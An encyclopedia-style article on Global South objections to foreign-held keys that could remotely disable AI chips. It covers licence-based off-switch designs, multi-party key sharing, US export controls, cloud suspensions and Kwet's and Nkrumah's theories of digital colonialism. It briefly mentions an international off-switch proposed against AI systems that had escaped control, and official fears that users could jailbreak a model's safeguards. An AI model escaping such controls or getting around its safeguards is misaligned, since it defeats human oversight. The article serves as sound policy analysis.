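# Digital colonialism objections to foreign control over AI compute in the Global South

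## What a foreign-held key over AI compute is

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, and most of the powerful ones are in data centres. Since about 2023, researchers who study AI risk have proposed fitting such chips with a lock that lets them run only while an outside party keeps approving their use. If that party is in another country, it can stop AI systems abroad without sending anyone there. Supporters want this power mainly as a safeguard against accidents and weapons, and partly to prevent rulers from turning a country's AI on its own population. Scholars and governments in the Global South (Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, most of it once under colonial rule) object that foreign control over infrastructure repeats colonial dependence, and such a lock would be a very direct form of foreign control. Their thesis, known as digital colonialism, is that foreign control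 of digital infrastructure gives outsiders lasting economic and political power over a society.

### Owning chips, operating them and stopping them

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, measure it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 such operations. Anyone who wants to control AI has a reason to start with compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, and sellers can withhold them.

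If a telecoms company in Accra buys two thousand AI chips, the company owns them and Ghana, where they are located, is the host state. The company may hire a foreign cloud firm to operate the chips, and that firm then decides who has an account and what software runs. The power to stop the chips usually comes with ownership, operation or physical presence. For example, the operator can suspend accounts, the utility can cut the electricity, and the government can send the police. Foreign governments also have influence through export controls and through operators that answer to their laws, but these act on the sale or the company rather than on the chips. A key makes the power to stop the chips independent of all these. It is a cryptographic secret whose holder can approve, or decline to approve, the running of a set of chips. A foreign keyholder, meaning a state, company or international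 body outside the host state, need not own any chips or employ anyone in Ghana.

Discussions of national control over AI tend to treat these powers as one. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates the traditional legal view of sovereignty, which concerns who owns the data and which regulations apply, from operational sovereignty, which concerns electricity, cooling, fibre and the ability to coordinate them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that keeping data inside the country can make a state look more independent than it is, because real autonomy depends on ownership, supply chains and where the hardware is located. A data centre in Accra with local owners, staff and power would do well on most of these measures, but if its chips contained a foreign-held key, someone abroad could still shut it down.

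### How an operating licence works

The lock works through an operating licence, a signed approval that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It would scatter thousands of small circuits across each chip and put every one of them in charge of some minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each circuit keeps a running count of how much work it may still do, its usage allowance, which stands at zero when the chip powers on. What follows is the same each time:

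1. The circuit generates a long random number and sends it out of the chip.
2. The chip's owner forwards the number to the keyholder.
3. The keyholder signs the number with the key. The signature is the licence, and it is good for that number only, so nobody can save an old licence and use it again.
4. The owner passes the licence back to the chip. The circuit checks it against the public half of the key, which the manufacturer has wired in permanently. The public half can verify signatures but cannot produce them.
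5. If the signature is genuine, the allowance goes up by a set amount. Every operation then takes one off. At zero the circuit stops doing its job until another licence arrives.

The mechanism needs little extra hardware. Petrie estimates that each circuit would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The chip also does not need an internet connection, because licences can be delivered by any channel, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). This suits data centres that keep their machines off the network for security.

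The chips halt when their allowance runs out unless the keyholder renews the licence. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch and chose it because no "off" signal could reliably reach chips in an unknown place, behind shielding and without a connection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, go further and call refusing to renew a licence the only reliable remote off-switch, since a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. The host state therefore loses the use of the chips whether the keyholder refuses to renew, cannot decide or has closed its office.

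How soon the chips halt depends on the length of the licence, which ranges from about a day to three months across the proposals. A ruler could keep using them for that long after the keyholder turned against the regime, and the country's hospitals would get only that much notice before the chips stopped.

Petrie leaves open who should hold the key, and mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. A domestic regulator would be the simplest choice, but it may be the worst one for protecting citizens from their government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that requiring a licence from the government of the place where the chip runs would give that government substantially more power over individual users, with obvious room for abuse. If the lock is meant to check a ruler, someone else must hold a key.

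### Proposals for sharing the keys

The idea of a shared switch came before the detailed designs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) called for a "symmetric international off-switch" involving the United States, Britain, China and other countries, to defend against AI systems that had escaped control.

The following year, Sastry and colleagues offered a mechanism by which several parties would share control over the "start switch" for large training runs, through digital votes and vetoes. The chips would begin work only once all the required parties had signed. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open. They presented the idea as speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They also warned that, while sharing the switch makes it harder for a lone actor to impose huge risks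 on everyone else, it could give enormous power to every party with a veto.

Sastry and colleagues also note that people with votes and vetoes need to know what they are voting on, but the details of a training run may be private or commercially sensitive. In Petrie's design, the keyholder receives a random number, which carries no information about what the chips are doing. A keyholder who wanted to cut off a secret police force but not a hospital would have to learn from another source which chips each one uses.

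In 2025 a three-part study for the British research funder ARIA described the shared version in detail. The study covers the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor that can inspect and block what goes in and out. Petrie and colleagues would let various parties set that processor's rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. A quorum is the number of keyholders who must approve before the chips run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the check in a few lines of code. The processor counts valid signatures from different authorised signers and accepts an update once *k* of the *n* signers have signed. The stated purpose is to prevent any single actor from imposing excessive restrictions.

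A state's power over the compute depends partly on whether it signs rules or operating licences. A rule, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, would normally bind all users alike. An operating licence can single out one device or one user, which makes it more useful against a particular ruler and more dangerous in the hands of a hostile keyholder. The simplest arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* requires every approver to sign any change to the rules. The rules also expire, perhaps every three months, but a majority could extend the existing ones so that no single approver can threaten the whole system by withholding its signature. The study concedes that with three approvers, two could still collude and make demands of the third.

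The study leaves open how many governments would have to sign an operating licence. The rule could require any one government from a set, a majority, or all of them. The study suggests requiring only one as a protection against abuse, because disabling anyone's chips would then take agreement among all the major states in the set. This would protect a chip owner from a single hostile power, but it wouldn't constrain a ruler who holds one of the keys, since that ruler could license chips at home without anyone else's agreement.

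According to the study, the approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, because they have the bargaining power to insist on a veto. The study also says smaller states might share one key as a bloc, because they would otherwise have little motive to join. In the most likely version of this scheme, then, a country such as Ghana would have a fraction of one key, and foreign states would hold the rest.

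Petrie and colleagues would soften a shutdown with a baseline of computing that always remains available, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could keep running without a licence, as could particular programs that the authorities had already approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues admit that this is technically very challenging. The exemption for small clusters is meant for those too weak to be dangerous, or so modest that restricting them would be impractical, so a national data centre would probably not qualify.

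Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a blunter control in the essay *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needs weekly signatures from all three of a group of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to keep running. The same signatures would work for every device in the world, so the bodies could approve all devices or none. Buterin wants it to be possible to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI began to look catastrophic, and he values the all-or-nothing rule because it would make it difficult to exempt militaries.

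The scheme exempts consumer hardware, and Buterin argues that aiming at less than 100% avoids forcing "draconian measures on small countries against their will". This reassures a country with hardly any industrial chips more than one that has just built a national data centre. The signing bodies could not stop one government's chips without stopping everyone's, so the scheme is close to useless as a guard against a particular ruler, but it also could not be used to single out a poor country for punishment.

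### What exists today

Nobody had built a shared lock of this kind by the spring of 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for feasibility and placed multi-party control of training runs in the lowest of four classes, "speculative", noting that no prototype exists. Open questions include how to select the signatories and what happens when one does not respond. These questions are most of what matters to a host state, though an engineer might treat them as details.

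Off-switches inside the chip were rated one class higher, as plausible but needing research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take eighteen months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

Some of the parts needed for such a lock are already on sale. The H100 contains keys that Nvidia fuses in at the factory, and it checks the signature on its own firmware before starting. Intel sells a product that switches processor features on by licence, and RAND, an American research institute, has proposed a comparable scheme in which AI chips would fall to 1% of their performance when a licence ran out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, calculated that a firmware update could bring a minimal version to existing chips within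 a year, provided they have certain common security features. These parts are still some way short of a lock that several states would trust. The controls that Ansari rates as deployable now are cruder ones, in which cloud companies close accounts and governments restrict exports.

Building an off-switch for AI compute may be easier than settling who should control it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favours building one, lists control of the switch as an open question. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political, because the capability creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable".

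### The condition behind both arguments

Simple arithmetic shows why the objection and the case for protection are so hard to separate. Suppose there are *n* keys, and the chips run only when at least *k* of the holders sign. Let *h* be the number of keys the ruler can control, whether or not the ruler owns them. A key held by a national court counts towards *h* if the ruler can bully the judges, and a key held by a friendly neighbour may count too.

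The ruler can run the chips alone exactly when *h* is at least *k*. If all the other holders withhold their signatures, only the ruler's *h* signatures are left, so the chips stop if *h* is less than *k*. The other holders can therefore stop the chips together whenever the ruler cannot run them alone, and only then.

Suppose there are five keys, and the chips need signatures from three of them to keep running. The government holds one key, a regulator it controls holds another, and three foreign bodies hold one each, so *n* = 5, *k* = 3 and *h* = 2. The government is one signature short. Any of the foreign bodies could supply it, but if all three refuse, the chips stop. If the government had one more key, it could keep the chips running even if every foreign body refused.

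| Keys within the ruler's reach (*h*) | Keys outside it | Does the ruler need an outside signature? | Can the other holders together stop the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No | No |
| 4 | 1 | No | No |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

The last two columns match in every row, and they would for any other *n* and *k*. Any arrangement that requires the ruler to get an outside signature also lets the outsiders, if they act together, shut the chips down. Doing so takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, which is three in this example. A higher *k* lowers that number but gives each holder more power.

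The same test applies to the proposals. Where a licence from any one government is enough, *k* is 1, and a government needs outside approval only if it has no key. Under Buterin's scheme *k* is 3, and any government that doesn't control all three international bodies needs outside approval every week.

The arithmetic does not require the other keyholders to be foreign. A domestic court or parliament that the ruler could not control would work just as well. The protection claim, that foreign keyholders protect citizens from their own rulers' abuse of AI, rests on the fear that a determined ruler would eliminate any such institution.

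Supporters of a quorum with *h* below *k* argue that it stops a ruler from running mass surveillance or automated policing on these chips without a signature from somebody beyond the ruler's power. They think ordinary users lose nothing as long as the keyholders keep signing for ordinary purposes. Critics object that hospitals, banks and ministries then work only while outsiders consent, and that the population did not elect those outsiders and cannot dismiss them. Some of them may represent the states that once ruled the country. Critics also see harm even before any refusal, because a government that knows its chips could stop will consider its keyholders' wishes when it sets trade policy or votes at the United Nations. Supporters answer that people under a dictator already have no say over the chips. Critics reply that a foreign veto gives those people no say either, and that it would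 remain after the dictator had gone.

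## Foreign control of Global South computing today and how it has been used

Foreign governments and companies can restrict AI computing in the Global South by refusing to sell chips, giving orders to the foreign firm that runs a data centre, ending a contract for cloud services or software, or withdrawing an AI model. Nobody outside Ghana or Brazil, however, has a key that can disable the AI chips there. The four powers work at very different speeds. After a refused chip sale, existing machines may keep running for years, whereas a model can be withdrawn in an evening, as two were in June 2026.

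### Export licences for chips

A country that builds an AI data centre will probably have to buy American-designed chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found American-designed processors in every AI project whose chips it could identify. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides who may buy these chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

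The US Bureau of Industry and Security gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, so the agency can require a licence even when the buyer and seller are in the same foreign country. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes that the agency can also change the rules without prior notice or public comment. The terms can change within months. In September 2025 the agency extended US restrictions to the affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. It suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, then extended the suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027. Buyers with a blacklisted shareholder don't know which terms will apply after that date.

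In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to limit purchases of advanced chips worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia fell in the middle tier, with a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, but an order of two thousand by a company in Accra would have used up part of Ghana's allowance.

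The cap did not depend on population, so India's was the same as Ghana's. Cloud companies based in top-tier countries could qualify for a status that exempted their data centres from the cap. A country that wanted more compute than the cap allowed would therefore have had a strong reason to let Microsoft or Amazon build data centres there.

Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply with the rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), which meant a deadline in mid-May. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps never bound anyone. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and American allies.

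The replacement rule took eighteen months and came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule, which keeps a licence requirement for three groups of countries on the US control lists and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The three groups include much of the Middle East and Central Asia as well as the embargoed states. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries after consulting one other senior official. Ghana is on none of these lists today, but it could be added without a vote in Congress.

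Washington chose the five because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up somewhere else. But the chips need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. Google can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes sense as a measure against smuggling, since American officials can punish an American company at home, but it also shifts control of computing from Brazilians to firms that answer to Washington.

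The other half of the rule applies everywhere, including Ghana. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in US export law. An H100 is rated at just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. If the company in Accra rented a thousand of its chips to Chinese customers, its next purchase of chips would need American approval.

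The embargo list also includes Sudan, Libya and Cuba, so the rule restricts what companies from some poor countries can rent abroad. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty would affect later purchases but would not switch off chips that are already running. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A host state therefore has to police its own data centres for the United States or risk damage to its trade.

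These controls serve American security, and US officials describe them that way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule to stop restricted users from reaching American technology through third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, linked the rule to growing concern about the use of AI in hacking and in designing biological weapons. Neither source mentions protecting people in countries such as Brazil or Malaysia from their own governments.

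The United States also attaches conditions to the chip sales it permits to China. In January, terms in the Federal Register (2026) limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen remote users. China has a comparable power over its own technology under its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. That law will matter more to host states if Chinese manufacturers sell more AI chips abroad.

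Enforcement of the November rule relies heavily on paperwork. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must find out who owns and controls their customers. Chips that reported their own location would give officials a more direct check. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed to require this, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software to do it. Location data alone cannot shut down a chip, but a foreign keyholder who wanted to shut down only one country's chips would need to know which ones they were.

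### Who runs the data centres

A government can also act through the company that operates a data centre, even one on another continent. International law lets states claim jurisdiction over their own nationals abroad, including companies. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the world's computing foreign governments could reach this way.

In 2024, researchers looked for data centre projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They put one standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity and followed up by hand. For each project, they used news reports, government announcements and industry sources to record who operated it, who paid for it and who supplied the hardware. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only provided money or machines. Chip numbers are public for few projects, so the researchers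 used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The investment totalled $360 billion, including money for data centres not yet built.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
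| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one project in five, but their projects are the large ones. The main weakness in the data is the last row, which covers unidentified operators. If all of them were American, the American share of investment would be 84% rather than 48%. Richardson and colleagues also put the foreign-operated share at about 53%, which seems slightly too high because it includes Chinese companies operating in China. Without those domestic projects, Chinese companies account for only 1% of investment, and the foreign share is about 49%.

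The sample behind these figures includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, and the study gives no separate total for poorer countries, so the figures do not describe the Global South. Its country-level details suggest a more mixed picture. American operators were common throughout the Americas, and in 26 countries they accounted for all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator. Chinese companies did so in eight countries, and their business was concentrated in Africa, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asia, including Bangladesh. Chile, Kenya and Namibia had both American and Chinese operators. India and South Africa were among the countries with large projects that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

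In Accra, then, the foreign government with power over local data centres may well be China's. Companies' nationalities are also less clear-cut than a table suggests. For example, the researchers' starting list classed Raxio, which runs data centres in several African countries, as American. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they exclude two years of very fast building.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with the 54% that is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. They acknowledge that this estimate is rough, and it is probably rougher than it looks, because the 54% comes from a count of very large data centres of all kinds, not AI chips.

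The best-known extraterritorial laws let governments obtain data from companies under their jurisdiction, but not order those companies to cut off a customer. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, including another government's files. Chinese security laws impose similar requirements on Chinese firms. To cut off a foreign customer, Washington normally uses sanctions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency can forbid American companies to deal with a foreign government, firm or person. The provider can then suspend the customer's account at once.

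The host state also has some power, since the building and staff are on its territory. Richardson and colleagues note that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates, and they expect Washington would have to negotiate with host countries. Negotiating would be harder for Namibia than for a country with a large market.

A country with no data centres has even less to bargain with. Researchers at the University of Oxford, including Vili Lehdonvirta and Zoe Hawkins, counted where large public cloud companies offer AI chips. Their first census covered six American and Chinese providers, and a later version added three European ones. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of big data centres), and 132 of these had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, and 75 were in the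 United States, China or the European Union. Brazil was the only country in South America with any of these regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

The census shows that a start-up in Lagos or Lima that rented from one of the big clouds had to use machines in another country. The start-up's own government and courts cannot send anyone to the building where those machines are. The census leaves out smaller local providers and private and government machines, so the rest of Africa may have AI chips that it did not count.

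Cloud companies have responded to these worries with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI that promise more domestic control over infrastructure, data and the running of models. According to the brief, they often change the form of a country's dependence. A local partner may hold the data while the chips, software and updates still come from abroad.

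A foreign-held key would change fairly little for an American-run data centre in Chile, which already depends on the US government continuing to allow it. It would change most for chips that have already arrived and that a local company or ministry operates, because no export licence can stop them after delivery and no foreign operator can suspend the account. These chips are the part of a country's computing that is freest from outside control, and the part a ruler could most easily use against the population.

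### Cloud and software contracts

Outsiders can stop a service more quickly by ending a contract. The provider decides to do this, usually for fear of breaking a sanctions law, and its standard terms generally let it suspend an account for that reason. The two best-known cases in the Global South involved office and design software, not AI, but customers who rent AI chips from a foreign cloud company face the same risk.

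The first was in Venezuela. On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed an order that froze the Venezuelan government's property and barred Americans from dealing with it. Its grounds included arbitrary arrests and interference with free expression under Nicolás Maduro, so it was at least partly aimed at a repressive ruler. On 7 October the American software company Adobe, which makes Photoshop, told all its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts and that they had until 28 October to download their files. At first Adobe said the order did not allow it to give refunds.

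The order applied only to the government, but Adobe read it as covering everyone, presumably because a small market was worth less to it than the risk of a penalty. Ending service would have hurt designers, students and journalists, who had nothing to do with the arrests, and would probably have had little effect on Maduro. Adobe changed course as the deadline arrived, after the US government granted it a licence to keep serving the country.

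The second case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian company that owns a large refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat and more than 6,000 petrol stations. The Russian state oil company Rosneft holds 49% of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara without warning. Staff lost their Outlook email and Teams, and Nayara moved to an Indian email provider.

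Nayara objected that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and it took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled. The refinery kept running throughout, so the direct harm fell on office staff. A similar suspension would do much more harm at a hospital that kept its patient records with Microsoft.

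The European Union imposed the sanctions, although the supplier was American and the customer was Indian. A host state that checks only the laws of its supplier's home country will therefore underestimate its exposure, because a multinational provider also has to consider the laws of every other large market where it does business.

### Access to AI models

Most people who use AI in the Global South send requests to a model running in a foreign company's data centre rather than renting chips themselves. The company can cut off their access at any moment.

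At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Kahn (2026) reported that it was doing so by late that evening.

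The Commerce Department used the same export control powers it uses for chips. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards against misuse (jailbreaking). Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details. It said the one technique it had seen demonstrated had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

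Americans regained access first. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (statement quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Foreign customers waited until 30 June, when the government relaxed the controls. In return, Anthropic promised closer cooperation, including early access for federal reviewers to test its future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

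As examples of harm to ordinary users in poorer countries, Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* describes a fraud-detection team, a farm advice start-up and a public helpline project that were building on the models on a Friday and were locked out by Saturday. He names none of them and gives no source, so they are better read as illustrations than as evidence. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and many customers could probably have switched to one of those. But a firm that had built a product around Fable 5 would still have had to find and redirect every call its software made to the model, which Greenberg Traurig advised clients to start doing at once.

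Schoemaker's general point holds even without named victims. Development agencies have treated access to AI as a matter of cost, infrastructure and skills, and he adds that somebody else can revoke it. He wants governments to write exit rights and open standards into contracts, so that a customer who loses one provider can move to another. He does not think every country should build its own models. He also values open models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody abroad can switch them off. But a downloaded model still needs chips, and a foreign-held key to those chips would restore much of the exposure that the open model removed.

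### How quickly service stopped and how it returned

| | Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the restriction | US president | European Union | US Commerce Department |
| From order to cut-off | 12 weeks (planned) | 4 days | Hours |
| Warning to customers | 3 weeks | None | None |
| Time without service | Little or none | About 8 days | 18 days |
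| What ended it | US licence for Adobe | Microsoft reversed its decision after Nayara sued | Talks between Anthropic and the US government |

The shortest of the proposed operating licences, at about a day, would have given users more time than Anthropic's customers had. Defenders of a shared key could fairly say that its rules would also be clearer, since everyone would know the expiry date and several parties would have to agree, whereas in these three cases one government or one company could act alone.

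The customers' own governments had little to do with how any of the three cases ended. Nayara came closest to compelling a result at home, which was possible because Microsoft has a large business in India that an Indian court can reach. Venezuelan users had to wait for Adobe to ask Washington. In 2026, foreign users may have regained access fairly quickly because the order had the side effect of shutting out American companies too, which gave Anthropic and its American customers the same reason to complain. If a key stopped only the chips in one small country, users there would have no such allies.

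Three cases that ended within weeks also make foreign control look less harmful than it has been. People in Cuba and Iran have lived with American restrictions on technology for decades, and neither country's government has fallen.

Only the Venezuelan order concerned abuse by a ruler, and it was private users who nearly lost their software. Of the other two, one served European policy towards Russia and the other served American cybersecurity. The US government, which has the most power over AI abroad, is also not an obvious guardian against surveillance. Bove reports that earlier in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

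## The digital colonialism argument applied to AI compute

Foreign governments and companies have mostly used their power over Global South computing for their own purposes, such as enforcing sanctions on Russia or protecting American cybersecurity. Scholars of digital colonialism would expect this, because they argue that former colonies gained political independence while outsiders kept control of the banks, mines and cables on which the new economies depended. Most of this scholarship concerns software, platforms and data, so foreign control over AI chips is a new case for it. Some parts of the argument fit that case much better than others.

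### Neo-colonialism, dependency and coloniality

Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, gave the idea its best-known form in *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965). He described a state that has "all the outward trappings of international sovereignty" while outsiders direct its economy and, through the economy, its policy. They may do this by paying part of the government's running costs, placing civil servants in powerful posts or controlling the banks.

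Ghana under Nkrumah accepted foreign investment that fitted its national plan. He did not object to foreign capital as such, but cared about who had the power to decide. By that test, a foreign firm may build and own a data centre in Accra on terms that Ghana sets, but a data centre that Ghanaians own and run fails if somebody abroad can stop its chips from working.

Sharing the keys among several foreign holders would not have satisfied him. He thought control could lie with "a consortium of financial interests" that belonged to no particular state, and gave the Congo as an example. He also called neo-colonialism "power without responsibility", because a colonial government at least had to justify its actions at home. A foreign keyholder might have to explain to its own voters why it had failed to stop a massacre, but rarely why a clinic in Kumasi had lost its computers.

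Nkrumah saw a weakness in the system. Great powers compete, so a dependent state can sometimes exchange one patron for another. Ghana has some of this freedom today, since both Chinese and American firms run data centres in Africa. It would keep that freedom if any one of several governments could unlock its compute, but if all of them had to approve, Ghana would have to stay on good terms with every one of them.

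Nkrumah's own government complicates the argument for both sides. By 1965 he had made Ghana a one-party state and was holding opponents without trial. J. B. Danquah, who had run against him for president, died in prison that February. Foreign control over Ghana's computing would have been a check on a ruler who needed one, but the countries most likely to hold that control, Britain and the United States, were among those he accused of neo-colonialism in his book.

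In Latin America a similar argument came out of economics. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries selling raw materials fall behind because their exports tend to lose value relative to the manufactured goods they import. Dependency theorists went further. Andre Gunder Frank argued that the development of rich countries had caused the underdevelopment of poor ones. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto stressed in 1969 that dependence works through alliances between foreign capital and local elites. They also thought that a dependent economy can grow, so by their account a country could acquire plenty of AI computing and still not control it.

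Govand Khalid Azeez and Vishal Rana apply these ideas to compute in their Diplomat article *Southeast Asia and the Mirage of Tech Sovereignty*. They argue that laws on where data is stored miss the real chokepoint, the machinery that processes it. Indonesia's rules pushed Amazon to open a data centre in Jakarta, but Indonesian organisations still rent foreign computing power to use the data. By their reading, Malaysia's 69-page industrial policy never mentions who will own or control the technology.

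Azeez and Rana overstate the case in places. They write that more than 150 countries have no computing infrastructure, but the Oxford census behind that figure counted only the big public clouds. Their main point still holds, and it suggests local ownership as the remedy. That remedy would fail if the chips required a foreign-held key, because Indonesia could own every chip in Jakarta and still need a foreign signature to use them.

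Colonial rule ranked peoples by race, and ranked their work and knowledge accordingly. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued that independence changed so little because this ranking outlived the empires. He called this the "coloniality of power". His idea is more relevant to whom the designers of a chip lock choose to trust than to who controls the chip. The most detailed scheme for sharing keys favours major powers because of their bargaining power, not race, but its keyholders would still probably include at least one former colonial power and no African state on its own.

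### Kwet's argument from South Africa

Michael Kwet, a sociologist who wrote his doctoral thesis on technology in South African schools, made the argument about digital infrastructure specifically. In a 2019 article in the journal *Race & Class*, Kwet held that American companies were reinventing colonialism through their control of technology, and took South Africa as his case. He had already sketched the argument in the Mail & Guardian's *Break the hold of digital colonialism* (2018) and later extended it in an essay for the Transnational Institute, *Digital colonialism*. Put together, it runs as follows:

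1. American firms control the software, hardware and network connections on which everything digital depends. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments, and by 2018 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM were opening cloud centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town.
2. Cloud computing removes the users' main defence. Free software lets people study and change the programs they use, but they cannot change a program that runs on a company's own machines.
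3. Control brings in rent. Companies charge for software and for access to their platforms, as Uber did when it took 25% of each South African fare.
4. Control also permits surveillance. The companies collect data and use it to improve their AI, which attracts more users and yields more data. American intelligence agencies obtain some of it from them.
5. Whoever runs a society's digital systems gains leverage over its politics and culture. Kwet reports that Microsoft tried to stop African governments from using Linux, a free operating system, in ministries and schools.
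6. Local leaders come to treat this order as the only one possible. Kwet's evidence is that the African National Congress and the opposition Democratic Alliance both embraced the "fourth industrial revolution", a slogan of the World Economic Forum.

A foreign-held signing key gives its holder almost pure control over hardware, and with it political leverage. By itself, the key produces neither rent nor surveillance, because the keyholder need not charge for signing and learns nothing about the users from it. Someone who thinks rent and surveillance are the main wrongs of digital colonialism therefore has less reason to object to a key than to an ordinary cloud contract with Amazon.

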